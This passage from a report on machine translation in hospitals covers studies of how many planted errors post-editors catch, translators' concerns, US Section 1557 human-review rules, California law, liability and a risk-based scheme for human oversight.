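The study did not measure how many dangerous errors the post-editors missed or test the effect of fatigue. At 7.1 minutes each, a translator could correct about 50 of these short texts in six hours, and might be less careful by the end.

The study is also weak evidence of what patients would understand. The caregivers spoke fluent English and had the original beside them, unlike a parent who reads only Somali.

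The recorded times leave out queues and administration, which account for most of the wait when a translation takes several days. Saving ten minutes of work on one sheet will not get it to a family before they leave. But six hours of work would yield about 50 corrected texts instead of 21, so the queue would shorten if the hospital kept the same number of translators.

### Errors that translators miss

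Researchers have measured how many errors professional translators miss by planting errors in machine translations and counting how many the translators fix. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The source texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and the translations contained 13 planted critical errors. Some translators saw plain text, and others saw coloured highlights on words that might be wrong.

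The six translators who worked without highlights fixed 44% of the planted errors. Three of them restored a "no" that had been deleted from a statement that researchers had found no significant differences, and only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers.

Translators fixed 60% to 63% of the errors when they had highlights. One automatic method marked the missing "no" in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw its highlights restored the word. Some translators called the highlights distracting, and most thought the highlights had not helped them find errors.

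In *Smarter edits*, Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced translators to correct machine translations of news and biomedical texts from English into Dutch, with no time limit. The translators fixed 62.5% of the planted critical errors without help and about 91% when software highlighted parts of the translation. When the software also suggested corrections, they fixed 84%, though the researchers think the difference may be due to chance.

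The correction rate with highlights is too high to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure that every planted error was highlighted. One of their two automatic methods found only 11 of the 16 errors. If translators fixed 91% of those 11 and 62.5% of the other five, they would fix about 82% overall. The true figure could be lower if people check unmarked text less carefully.

These percentages do not apply directly to discharge instructions. A wrong acronym in an abstract, which none of Sarti and colleagues' unaided translators fixed, may be harder to spot than a wrong dose. Those translators also had no glossary, and both teams used older translation models than those available in December 2026. Even so, professional translators missed errors that reversed the meaning of a sentence. If 10 of every 100 drafts contained a dangerous error and translators fixed between 44% and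 62.5% of them, about four to six sheets with a dangerous error would still reach patients. Translating from scratch would not remove the risk either, since Seattle's professional translations also contained errors.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people correct machine translation errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French translations of research abstracts about language technology. Four people with a background in translation or linguistics left 131 of 358 machine errors uncorrected (37%). Experts in the subject, who mostly worked on their own papers, left 68 of 353 (19%). However, the experts introduced errors into correct passages 33 times, compared with 26 for the other group.

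Some members of the translation group were students or teachers, so the comparison probably understates what specialist translators can do. It still suggests that medical translators need medical knowledge as well as two languages, and a clinician to ask about what they don't know. In the same study, the translation group's final texts tended to be worse when the software's draft was worse, which would fit the Somali result in Boston but not the Armenian one.

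Post-editors can introduce errors too. Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 students correct ChatGPT-4.5's Spanish translation of a short German news item about inflation. The researchers recorded 132 problems or unnecessary changes. About half involved ChatGPT's own errors, 21% were errors that students introduced into correct text, and 28% were harmless changes of wording. The students had limited German, so professionals would probably do better. But the same person can trust fluent sentences and rewrite acceptable ones, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully someone has checked.

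A second review helps only if the reviewer reads the translation critically. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* reports on an older experiment in which reviewers did not make significantly more changes to raw machine output than to text that post-editors had already corrected. Tamchyna, one of the researchers, suspected that the reviewers expected the translations to be correct. A hospital that adds a second review should therefore check that the reviewer finds errors, perhaps by inserting a few known ones and removing any that remain before release.

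### Capacity, pay and skill

Many health systems have too few translators to meet demand, according to Lopez and colleagues, and overloaded teams leave some patients without a translation. Post-editing helps a hospital's existing translators produce more, but it doesn't help with languages for which no translator is available. The software's drafts are often worst in those same languages, so post-editing may also save little time per page, as it did in Armenian.

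Discharges at night and at weekends create a different shortage. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one translator on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A hospital might justify that for Spanish, but for a language that comes up twice a week it would have to share translators with other hospitals or use an outside company. A fast draft is of little use if that company can't correct it until Monday. Lopez and colleagues suggest contracts under which companies correct the hospital's drafts instead of translating from scratch.

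How hospitals pay for this work could affect its quality. One translator in Sarti and colleagues' study complained that post-editing is often poorly paid and leaves people less in touch with the text. Suppose a company pays half its usual per-word rate for correction. At the Boston speeds, an Armenian post-editor would earn about 42% less per hour than for translating from scratch, while a Somali one would earn more than two and a half times as much. Post-editors paid this way earn less per hour if they take the time to repair a bad draft than if they release it quickly. Paying by the hour would avoid this.

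Some also worry that translators who only correct drafts will lose the ability to judge them. Mihalache and Varela Salinas cite an argument that AI can gradually weaken expertise by giving people fewer chances to solve problems themselves. Early evidence from training is mildly reassuring. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) compared 16 trainee post-editors with 11 trainees who translated from scratch. After two years, the post-editors averaged 2.05 fluency errors and the others 4.91. The post-editors also made fewer accuracy errors (6.44 compared with 8.32), a difference just short of statistical significance. But the machine's drafts may have produced much of that advantage, so the result does not show how well the post-editors would translate without them.

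### A plan for hospitals

Lopez and colleagues propose a way to introduce LLM translation with human correction, but do not report a trial. They would first test the model on old documents, away from patients. They would then run a small pilot with one language, one type of document or a few translators, for perhaps two weeks. Hospitals would add languages and documents only where the drafts proved reliable. For example, they might add routine Spanish discharge summaries early and Korean surgical consent forms later.

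Two weeks may be too short to catch a rare dangerous error, especially in a language with few requests. Small hospitals may not be able to run such tests. Slator's *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a later proposal, from a Stanford group that includes Lopez, to centralise the testing so that community and rural hospitals could rely on shared results.

In the proposed workflow, the draft appears in the record system that translators already use, alongside their glossaries and saved translations. For each request, the system logs many of the details needed to trace an error, as well as the editing time and any flag for harmful output. A hospital investigating a case like the Somali one could check the log to see whether a translator had released a poor draft after four minutes with hardly a change.

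The system would occasionally prompt translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited, to discourage them from accepting drafts too readily. The idea is sensible but untested. Translators might dismiss the prompt without thinking, or avoid it by making needless changes, which could add errors like those the students introduced.

The hospital would then train the model further on the translations that its translators had approved, which Lopez and colleagues call "gold-standard data". That label overstates their quality if translators miss a third or more of critical errors, because the model would learn from those errors. It would be safer to train only on translations that a second translator had checked independently.

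The plan also has software rewrite messy English notes before translating them. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* points out that Lopez and colleagues rely on an LLM for this step despite warning elsewhere that LLMs hallucinate. If the rewrite changed a dose, a translator who saw only the rewritten English would preserve the error, so the translator also needs to see the clinician's original text.

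Slator also notes that the plan gives no method for measuring how quickly translations arrive or how many patients get one. The log would supply some of the data on speed, but the hospital would have to match translations to discharges to count the patients.

One of the plan's tests addresses the gap the Boston study left. A clinician picks five key points from a discharge summary and turns them into open questions. A patient representative then reads only the translation and answers the questions. A wrong answer about when to take a medicine would reveal a problem, whether the translator had missed an error or the text was too hard to follow.

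Cost is another obstacle because insurers do not pay hospitals for using an LLM. Lopez and colleagues put the cost of renting one powerful graphics processor at about $4.74 an hour in May 2025, and suggest that hospitals share equipment or pay a provider per use. They expect savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions to offset some of the expense, but no trial of post-editing has shown such savings.

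### Translators' objections to the new role

Translators fear losing their jobs, professional standing and autonomy. They spent years learning to write in another language, and hospitals now want them to approve sentences written by software. Briva-Iglesias finds the usual name for this arrangement, "human-in-the-loop", dehumanising and prefers "post-editing". He adds that translation researchers already knew about the time savings that Brewster and colleagues reported, and that researchers in medical informatics and translation studies too often ignore each other's work.

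Some objections concern quality as well as status. Mihalache and Varela Salinas argue that pressure to work fast leaves post-editors less time to think about either text. In the older experiment that Slator described, translators clearly preferred starting from an imperfect match in a store of earlier translations to starting from machine output. One reason may be that a person wrote the earlier translation, so its wording had already passed human judgement.

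Lopez and colleagues reply that translators should keep treating the software's text as a first draft and remain responsible for the final version, and that US rules requiring human review protect this role. They would let translators decline the software for some projects and spend the time it saves on more complex work. But they want hospitals to increase its use over time, so the freedom to decline may shrink. Translators would have a firmer guarantee if they could discard any draft they judge too poor to correct and be paid in full for starting again.

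Translators reasonably fear losing work, but much of the translation that hospitals need is not being done. At the New England hospital described earlier, most patients who preferred a language other than English received no discharge instructions in that language. A hospital that used post-editing to reach these patients could need as many translators as before, or more, but if it used the time saved to cut staff, most of these patients would still receive their instructions in English.

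Translators' views also depend on the tool. In van Tellingen and colleagues' study, six of the eight translators thought that suggested corrections made them faster, though on average they were no faster when timed, and seven thought that the suggestions improved the translation. Some of Sarti and colleagues' translators welcomed post-editing because it let them concentrate on details and cultural questions. Lopez and colleagues recommend designing the drafts, error flags and screens with translators from the start. Hospitals could then also learn from the translators which drafts are not worth correcting.

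## What the law requires of human review

An American hospital that pays translators to correct its machine translations is usually meeting a legal duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. This section bans discrimination, including discrimination based on national origin, in health care that receives federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued detailed rules under it in 2024, and the department's Office for Civil Rights enforces them. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that the ban protects people with limited English and applies to almost every organisation in the health system.

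### The review clause, part by part

The clause on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text as it stood on 20 July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English;
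- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

One condition is enough to require human review. A form for refusing treatment concerns a patient's rights, and a letter about insurance cover concerns benefits. "Meaningful access" is broader and means that a language barrier does not keep someone from the care they need. The rule has no list of critical texts. Haynes (2026) interviewed Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer, for the California Health Care Foundation in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*. Jang said that federal rules clearly require a human in the loop but do not clearly define what is critical. Each hospital therefore has to decide which texts are critical.

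Accuracy is clearly essential for a dose or a list of symptoms that mean a patient should return. The condition about complex, non-literal or technical language depends on how the source is written, regardless of the likely harm. A leaflet on how a pacemaker works therefore needs review even if no patient will act on it. Even a short instruction such as "Hold the warfarin" meets this condition, because "hold" is not literal. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) concludes that many health care documents probably meet at least one condition.

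The reviewer must be a *qualified human translator*. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, defines this term. Besides the usual language skills and ethics, the translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and must translate "without changes, omissions, or additions". An employee's claim to be bilingual is not enough. The definition does not name a certificate, so hospitals can choose how to test translators.

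The word "human" rules out a second AI model as the reviewer. A doctor who compares an English original with a back-translation doesn't qualify either, because they can't read the translation itself. Even a trained interpreter qualifies only if they have also demonstrated skill in writing.

The clause applies to all languages and all software. A hospital has the same duty for Spanish, where machine translation has done well in tests, as for Somali, where it has done badly. A uniform duty is easy to state and does not depend on a vendor's accuracy figures, but it requires translators to spend time on the drafts least likely to need correction.

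The wording does not limit the clause to texts that a hospital sends out. If a patient writes in Spanish about black stools and software translates the message for a nurse, accuracy is just as essential as in a discharge sheet. On this reading, a workflow that translates, ranks and answers such messages without a translator would break the rule. It is unclear whether the Office for Civil Rights would apply the clause to incoming messages, because its letter described unreviewed translations only in documents for patients.

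### A reminder, a discharge sheet and a consent form

| Text | Critical to rights, benefits or access? | Is accuracy essential? | Complex, non-literal or technical? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with a date, time and place | Arguably, because a wrong date could cost the patient the visit | For the date and time | No | Debatable |
| Reminder that adds "hold your blood thinner" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
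| Discharge instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Consent form for surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a simple reminder, a hospital can avoid the debate by having a translator approve a template once. Ordinary software can then insert the date and time without translating anything. But if an LLM translates each reminder afresh, the wording may differ from the approved version.

Discharge instructions are harder to review because clinicians often add their own text. A hospital can have its stock paragraphs reviewed in advance, but a translator has to review a new sentence about one patient's medicines when the clinician writes it.

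Consent forms are mostly standard, so hospitals have time to get them translated properly, but a reviewed form does not replace the conversation with the patient. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights letter, an interpreter must convey a treatment option so that the patient fully understands the consequences of agreeing or refusing.

### How thorough, how soon and with what proof

The rule requires a translator to review the text but does not define "review". It doesn't specify whether the translator must compare every sentence with the source, how much time to allow, or whether someone else should check the result. A translator who reads only the Spanish translation could claim to have reviewed it.

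Other parts of the rule make such a quick reading hard to defend. The rule requires all language assistance to be "accurate and timely" and defines a qualified translator as someone who can translate without omissions. A hospital that releases a sheet with a missing medicine has probably failed to provide accurate assistance, even if a translator looked at it. But the rule sets no tolerable error rate, and professional translators in experiments often missed planted errors.

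The clause also does not specify whether review must come before the patient receives the text. The December 2024 letter suggests that it normally must. The Office for Civil Rights gives the example of an emergency medical technician who has to treat someone immediately and has no other language help. The technician may reasonably use machine translation while somebody finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the machine's output "as soon as practicable". This exception would be unnecessary if hospitals could always review translations afterwards.

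The letter does not settle what a hospital should do when a family is ready to leave at eleven at night and no Vietnamese translator is on duty. This is a staffing problem, not an emergency like the technician's. The safest course under the rule is probably to have a phone interpreter go through the instructions aloud and to send the reviewed translation later. Giving the family an unreviewed translation as well would let them refer to it at home, but the hospital would be taking a legal risk.

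This advice is the agency's reading of the rule, and a footnote says the letter does not bind the public. A court could read the clause differently.

Hospitals must have the more important texts reviewed, but for texts that meet none of the three conditions, the Office only advises them to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. Nguyen points out that when the Office issued the 2024 rule months earlier, it considered and rejected requirements that a translator review every machine translation and that hospitals notify patients whenever they used one.

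The machine-translation clause requires no particular proof of review. In an investigation, the Office gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication and considers how well the hospital's written language access procedures work. The records a hospital uses to trace errors would also be the obvious evidence of review.

Youdelman and de Kervor write that organisations must ensure that any outside translators or interpreters they use are qualified. Some agencies now start from an AI draft, so a hospital's contract could require the agency to disclose when it does this and to name the translator who corrected the draft.

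### Why an interpreting app does not meet the duty

The Office for Civil Rights describes machine translation in its letter as automated translation that is "text based". A phone app that turns a doctor's speech into spoken Arabic does not clearly fit that description. But Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reported that the definition HHS proposed in 2022 included text-based translation "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". Many interpreting apps convert speech to text, translate the text, and then read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Youdelman and de Kervor read the review duty as covering both speech-based and text-based tools.

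The disagreement matters less than it seems because a separate clause covers live conversation. When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. The rule defines a qualified interpreter as a person, who must also preserve the speaker's tone and keep the conversation confidential. Software doesn't meet that definition, however accurate it is, so the hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter even if a vendor claimed its product outperformed certified ones.

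Review also works poorly for speech, because the patient may already have acted on a mistake by the time someone finds it. A later check is possible only if the app kept a transcript or recording.

Haynes writes that HHS has ruled out AI as a substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts, and cites the December 2024 letter. The letter contains no such statement. Haynes's conclusion is still close to correct in practice, because the duty to offer a qualified interpreter already covers those conversations.

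The rule requires hospitals to offer language assistance but does not oblige patients to accept it, so a patient could turn down an interpreter and ask to use an app for privacy, as some patients in Geneva might have done. If the patient instead wants an adult companion to interpret, they must ask in private with a qualified interpreter present, the companion must agree, the arrangement must be appropriate in the circumstances, and the hospital must document it. The rule sets no matching conditions for apps. A cautious hospital could follow the same steps, since a patient can't freely decline an interpreter if the offer was mistranslated.

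### Federal law since 2025

The review clause has survived several changes in federal policy. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the order applies only to federal agencies and does not change hospitals' duties under civil rights law. The National Immigration Law Center made a similar argument in *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary on new Justice Department guidance.

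In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a case about gender identity rather than language, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. The Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the rule's other provisions remain in force. When HHS announced the notice on 1 June 2026, it said the Office for Civil Rights would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination.

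The more important change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also bans national-origin discrimination in federally funded programmes. Regulations under Title VI used to cover *disparate impact*, where a policy unintentionally harms one group more than others. The Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The National Health Law Program objected that the change removed a tool against policies that harm people with limited English (*NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*). On 23 July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations.

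A hospital that sends out unreviewed Somali translations to save money is a typical case of disparate impact. It may intend no harm, but its Somali-speaking patients get worse information than its English-speaking ones. Under Title VI, the Office for Civil Rights would now have to show intent to discriminate, although it can still use statistical disparities as part of the evidence. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI and that in 2001 the Supreme Court had already barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under that law.

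The Section 1557 review clause should be easier to enforce because it sets out a specific task. An investigator can check whether the text met one of the three conditions and whether a qualified translator reviewed it, without proving why the hospital skipped the review. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital could therefore argue that the language rules also go beyond intentional discrimination, and HHS's reasons for the July change might support that argument. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have struck down the review clause on that ground.

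The Office for Civil Rights does not appear to have announced a case over unreviewed machine translation either. It still pursues other communication cases. In September, it reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026), but that was a disability case. Hospitals therefore still have no enforcement decision showing how thorough a review must be.

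### California

About 6.4 million Californians, or 17.2%, speak English less than very well. Haynes lists California laws that add to the federal duties. The Dymally-Alatorre Act requires state agencies to provide bilingual staff and translated materials when at least 5% of the people they serve speak the same non-English language. The Knox-Keene Act requires managed care plans to provide free interpreting and to translate important documents. Contracts under Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, impose similar duties on plans and their providers. According to Haynes, neither federal nor California rules currently recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified medical interpreter.

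Two attempts to strengthen the state's rules failed. The governor vetoed AB 843, which would have required health plans and insurers to offer qualified interpreters and use qualified translators (GovBuddy, *AB 843*). AB 1242 would have excluded AI without human review from the definitions of a qualified interpreter and translator (Nguyen), but a committee held it on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1242*). The bill mainly concerned state agencies, so passing it would not have set a general rule for private hospitals.

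California's disclosure law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer when generative AI produces a clinical message to a patient and no qualified person reviews it. The law covers both spoken and written messages, and the provider must also tell patients how to reach a human. Routine administrative messages, such as those about scheduling, are exempt.

AB 3030 waives its disclaimer requirement only when a licensed or certified health care provider reviews the message, while federal law requires review by a qualified translator. Suppose an LLM translates a discharge sheet into Korean and a hospital translator corrects it. The hospital has met the federal requirement, but the sheet may still need a disclaimer because translators are not usually licensed health care providers. If a doctor who reads no Korean approves the sheet instead, the hospital might claim the exemption from the disclaimer but would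 still violate the federal rule. It is also unclear whether AI has "generated" a message that a clinician wrote and software only translated. A hospital can avoid both questions by adding the disclaimer to every LLM translation.

Texas also requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in health care services or treatment, according to Nguyen. These notices don't correct errors, and a patient warned that a translation may be wrong still can't tell which sentence to doubt, so the notice should at least include instructions for reaching an interpreter.

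Most of the Californian organisations that Haynes interviewed keep people in the process. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge. They now spend five to ten minutes correcting a draft from the AI company Jaide Health. In its own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, Jaide rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries "medically acceptable". The hospital does not use this figure to justify skipping review. To meet the federal rule, it must ensure that the interpreters also qualify as translators.

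Contra Costa Health's policy requires a human to be involved in all direct communication with patients. Clinicians have some discretion in emergencies, for example to use machine translation to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. Under the federal letter, a qualified translator would still have to check those translations afterwards. Health Plan of San Joaquin has translators review every machine draft and does not use AI interpreting. Some customers of the start-up Opalite Health already use its interpreting software for clinical discussions. The company flags medium- and high-risk content for human review, but flagging content during a conversation does not replace offering an interpreter.

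Haynes also sketches a system with three levels of oversight based on risk, from AI alone to a mandatory human interpreter. The system is a hypothetical guide for policymakers and gives hospitals no legal protection. For example, it would let AI alone handle non-urgent portal messages, but the federal rule would require a translator to review any that contain a dose or technical language.

### Medical devices and other countries

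Translation software can also come under medical-device law, depending mainly on what its maker intends it to do. US law defines a device as a product intended for uses such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia use similar definitions. A tool that only translates a clinician's instructions into Spanish would normally fall outside these definitions because its purpose is communication. Software that also uses a patient's message to determine how urgently they need care has a medical purpose and is much more likely to be a device, even if it is labelled a translation tool.

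The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of the American review clause. Its strictest relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment and systems for triaging emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and override them. Ordinary document translation would not normally be high-risk. Developers of AI that interacts directly with people must also make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious.

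Quietly extending a translation tool to summarise and rank messages could have legal consequences in Europe. Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital could take on these duties without buying new software, for example by rewriting an LLM's instructions so that it triages emergency patients.

In England, 2018 NHS guidance for primary care advised against automated online translation because there was no assurance of its quality. The guidance does not create a statutory duty of review, and it predates today's language models. The American approach instead allows machine translation of important texts as long as a qualified translator reviews the output.

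### Who is liable for an error

Suppose a machine translation wrongly tells a patient to keep taking warfarin, the translator reviewing it misses the error and the patient bleeds. The patient could sue the hospital, the clinician, the translation company or the software's maker. In a malpractice case, the patient would generally have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A documented review would help the hospital's defence but would not guarantee success, particularly if the translator had spent four minutes on a long document. If the hospital had skipped a required review, the patient could use this as evidence of carelessness.

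The available cases concern a lack of competent interpreters, not AI. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a National Health Law Program study of 35 American malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. Damages, settlements and legal fees came to more than $5 million. Providers had not used competent interpreters in 32 of the cases, and relatives or friends, including two children, had interpreted in 12. The study shows that poor communication can lead to costly litigation, but not how a judge would divide the blame between a hospital and a software company.

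One clinician at Aliados Health, a Californian network of community clinics, told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That is a sensible working rule for English notes, but it is harsh on a doctor who has to sign a Vietnamese document they can't read, and it could excuse the hospital too easily. Federal law places the duty to provide a qualified translator on the organisation, so a hospital can't meet it by collecting a clinician's signature.

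Contracts can divide the cost of a mistake between the hospital and its vendor, but they don't remove the hospital's duties to the patient. In the EU, injured people may find it easier to claim compensation directly from software makers under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which could be difficult if the hospital had kept only the final translation.

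The choice of tool creates a separate privacy risk. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits what a hospital can do with patients' information. Haynes reports that Google does not sign the agreement HIPAA requires for the free version of Google Translate, but that a hospital can lawfully use Microsoft's translation service with an agreement and the right settings. A nurse who pastes a named patient's discharge sheet into a free website could therefore breach the patient's privacy, even if a qualified translator later confirms that the translation is correct.

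## How much human oversight each use needs

US law sets one duty of human review for all languages but leaves hospitals to decide how thorough the review should be. *Calibrated oversight* means human review whose amount and kind match the likely harm of an error and the reviewer's real ability to catch it. To work out what that means for a particular use, a hospital has to answer four questions:

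- How often does the system make errors in this language and this kind of task?
- How much harm could an error do?
- Can the reviewer catch it?
- What would patients lose while they wait for the review?

Published schemes rely mainly on the second question. Kokorelias and colleagues sort uses into three risk levels. For scheduling notices, staff check that they have chosen the right language and that the text is understandable. For routine discharge instructions, a clinician or other staff member verifies the translation and uses teach-back, with a bilingual check "if feasible". Consent and other sensitive conversations need a professional interpreter. Haynes sketches a similar hypothetical scheme for California.

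Neither scheme sets different levels of review for different languages. Under the first, a nurse who can't read Somali could verify a Somali discharge sheet, even though Azure's translator made a clinically impactful error in 92% of Somali sections.

### Counting the harm that remains

The first three questions fit into one formula. For errors of each severity *s*, let *e*ₛ be the number of errors the software makes, *d*ₛ the share that the reviewer catches, and *h*ₛ the harm that each missed error does. Then

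remaining harm = Σ *e*ₛ × (1 − *d*ₛ) × *h*ₛ

Suppose a hospital machine-translates 1,000 discharge sheets and a translator reviews them. The numbers below are invented and the harm points are arbitrary units, but the three severity levels resemble those that Martos and colleagues used.

| Severity | Errors in 1,000 sheets | Harm points per error | Share caught | Harm without review | Harm after review |
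|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays care | 60 | 1 | 80% | 60 | 12 |
| Impairs care | 30 | 10 | 60% | 300 | 120 |
| Injures the patient | 10 | 100 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | | 71% | 1,360 | 632 |

The translator catches 71% of the errors but removes only 54% of the harm, because the most dangerous errors are also the ones the translator misses most often. This is plausible, since a fluent but wrong instruction such as "keep taking the warfarin" is harder to notice than a garbled sentence. Catching one more of the ten errors that injure patients would remove 100 points of harm, while catching every remaining error that delays care would remove only 12. A translator who is short of time should therefore start with medicines, doses, negatives and reasons to return.

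The harm points are value judgements that affect the result. If an injury counted for 20 points instead of 100, the same review would remove 59% of the harm. Patients should have a say in how these points are set and in how to balance accuracy against delay. Martos and colleagues warn against making assumptions about how families prioritise quality and speed.

To answer the fourth question, the hospital can compare the harm of releasing a text with the harm of waiting. In the example, releasing all the sheets unreviewed causes 1,360 points of harm. Waiting for review causes 632 points, plus any harm families suffer while they wait. Waiting is better if that extra harm is below 728 points, or about seven injuries per 1,000 families. A ten-minute review would almost certainly meet this condition, but a three-day review might not if the sheet explains which symptoms need urgent care that night.

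But hospitals can usually have a phone interpreter explain the instructions at once and provide the reviewed sheet later. This reduces the harm of waiting, so even a slow review may be worthwhile.

### Matching a professional translation

A hospital might reasonably want a reviewed machine translation to contain no more errors than a professional one. If professionals make errors at a rate *e*ₚ and the software at a higher rate *e*ₐ, the reviewer must catch a share *d* of at least

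*d* = 1 − *e*ₚ / *e*ₐ

In Vietnamese, for example, Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 60 machine-translated sections and 20 professionally translated ones. To match the professional translations, a reviewer would have to repair 40 of the 60 faulty sections, or 67%. The table gives this threshold for each language, both for sections and for whole instructions.

| Language | Faulty sections to repair | Faulty whole instructions to repair |
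|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0% | 50% |
| Chinese | 62% | 33% |
| Vietnamese | 67% | 54% |
| Somali | 86% | 67% |

Reaching even the lower figures for whole instructions requires a high repair rate for individual sections, because an instruction counts as repaired only when every faulty section in it is correct. The faulty Somali instructions had about four faulty sections each. If these sections were evenly spread, a translator would have to repair about 91% of them to make two thirds of the instructions free of impactful errors. The Spanish figure of 50% may be due to chance.

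In the experiments with planted errors, professional translators working without aids fixed between 44% and 62.5% of critical errors. If reviewers fixed 62.5%, review would just reach the section threshold for Chinese, but not for Vietnamese or Somali. The comparison is rough because those experiments used other languages and kinds of text.

Reviewers can do better when they know both the language and the case. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though these reviewers were checking notes rather than translations. The paper also reports that omissions are especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

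The thresholds hold only if the software's errors and the professionals' errors are equally severe. If the software's errors were twice as harmful on average, the Vietnamese threshold would rise from 67% to 83%. The thresholds also hold only if reviewers add no errors. In Spanish, 138 machine-translated sections had no impactful error. A reviewer who introduced an impactful error into 3% of them would create about four new errors, and would have to repair four of the ten original ones to bring the total back to ten.

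These figures also apply only to the version of Azure's translator in that study. A newer model that made half as many errors in Somali would need a reviewer who caught 72% of them. The professional standard may also be too lenient for Chinese, where the professionals' own translations scored poorly, and too strict where the patient would otherwise get no translation.

### Rules for five uses

The table applies the four questions to five uses, within the limits of the US duty of review. Nobody appears to have tested these rules as a set.

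| Use | Who reviews, and when | What brings in a human interpreter | If no interpreter is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | A qualified translator approves each template before its first use | The patient replies with a question or mentions a symptom | Staff send an approved message with an emergency number and arrange a call |
| Discharge instructions | A qualified translator checks the text before the family receives it | Every discharge conversation across a language barrier | Staff use an app with demonstrations and arrange an interpreted call as soon as possible |
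| Urgent triage at night | Nobody can check the speech before the other person hears it, so an interpreter checks the key answers afterwards | The patient's arrival | Staff examine and treat the patient, using an app, and keep trying to reach an interpreter |
| Consent to surgery | A qualified translator approves the form in advance | Every consent conversation across a language barrier | Staff postpone surgery that can wait and follow emergency rules for surgery that can't |
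| Agent-drafted portal reply | A clinician approves the advice, then a qualified translator checks the final wording before it goes out | A danger symptom, a change of medicine or a confused reply | Staff send an approved holding message and escalate anything that may be urgent |

The main risk with an appointment reminder is that any error in the template will be repeated in every copy. If a hospital sends the template 10,000 times, 20 minutes of careful review is worth the time. Staff still have to check that they have recorded each patient's language correctly.

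For discharge instructions, time is a bigger obstacle than price. The median instruction in the Seattle sample had 243 words. Translating it would cost about $24 to $73 at the 10 to 30 cents a word that Haynes reports from California. Staff should request the review when they start planning the discharge rather than wait until the family is about to leave.

Urgent triage at night is different because waiting can be dangerous. Contra Costa Health, a county health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages. Its staff told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages that neither the system nor its backup interpreting company could cover. Singh and colleagues suggest their app could be used in urgent and after-hours care, but they tested it only on scripted conversations between English and Spanish.

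When AI interprets live speech, the speakers themselves have to notice its errors. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, the speakers would have had to catch and correct the Google app's clinically significant errors in 24 of 28 passages (86%) to match the interpreters. The study also left out patients' speech, on which triage mostly depends.

A practical safeguard is to let the app's output raise a patient's priority but never lower it. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, describes a hypothetical patient who uses an idiom for tightness in the chest. The software translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician puts off further tests. Under the safeguard, any complaint about the chest would lead to the usual urgent tests, whichever word the app used. Some of those tests would be unnecessary, which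 is acceptable if the app is used occasionally at night but would be expensive if it were used routinely. Once an interpreter is on the line, they should ask again about symptoms, allergies and medicines before anyone sends the patient home.

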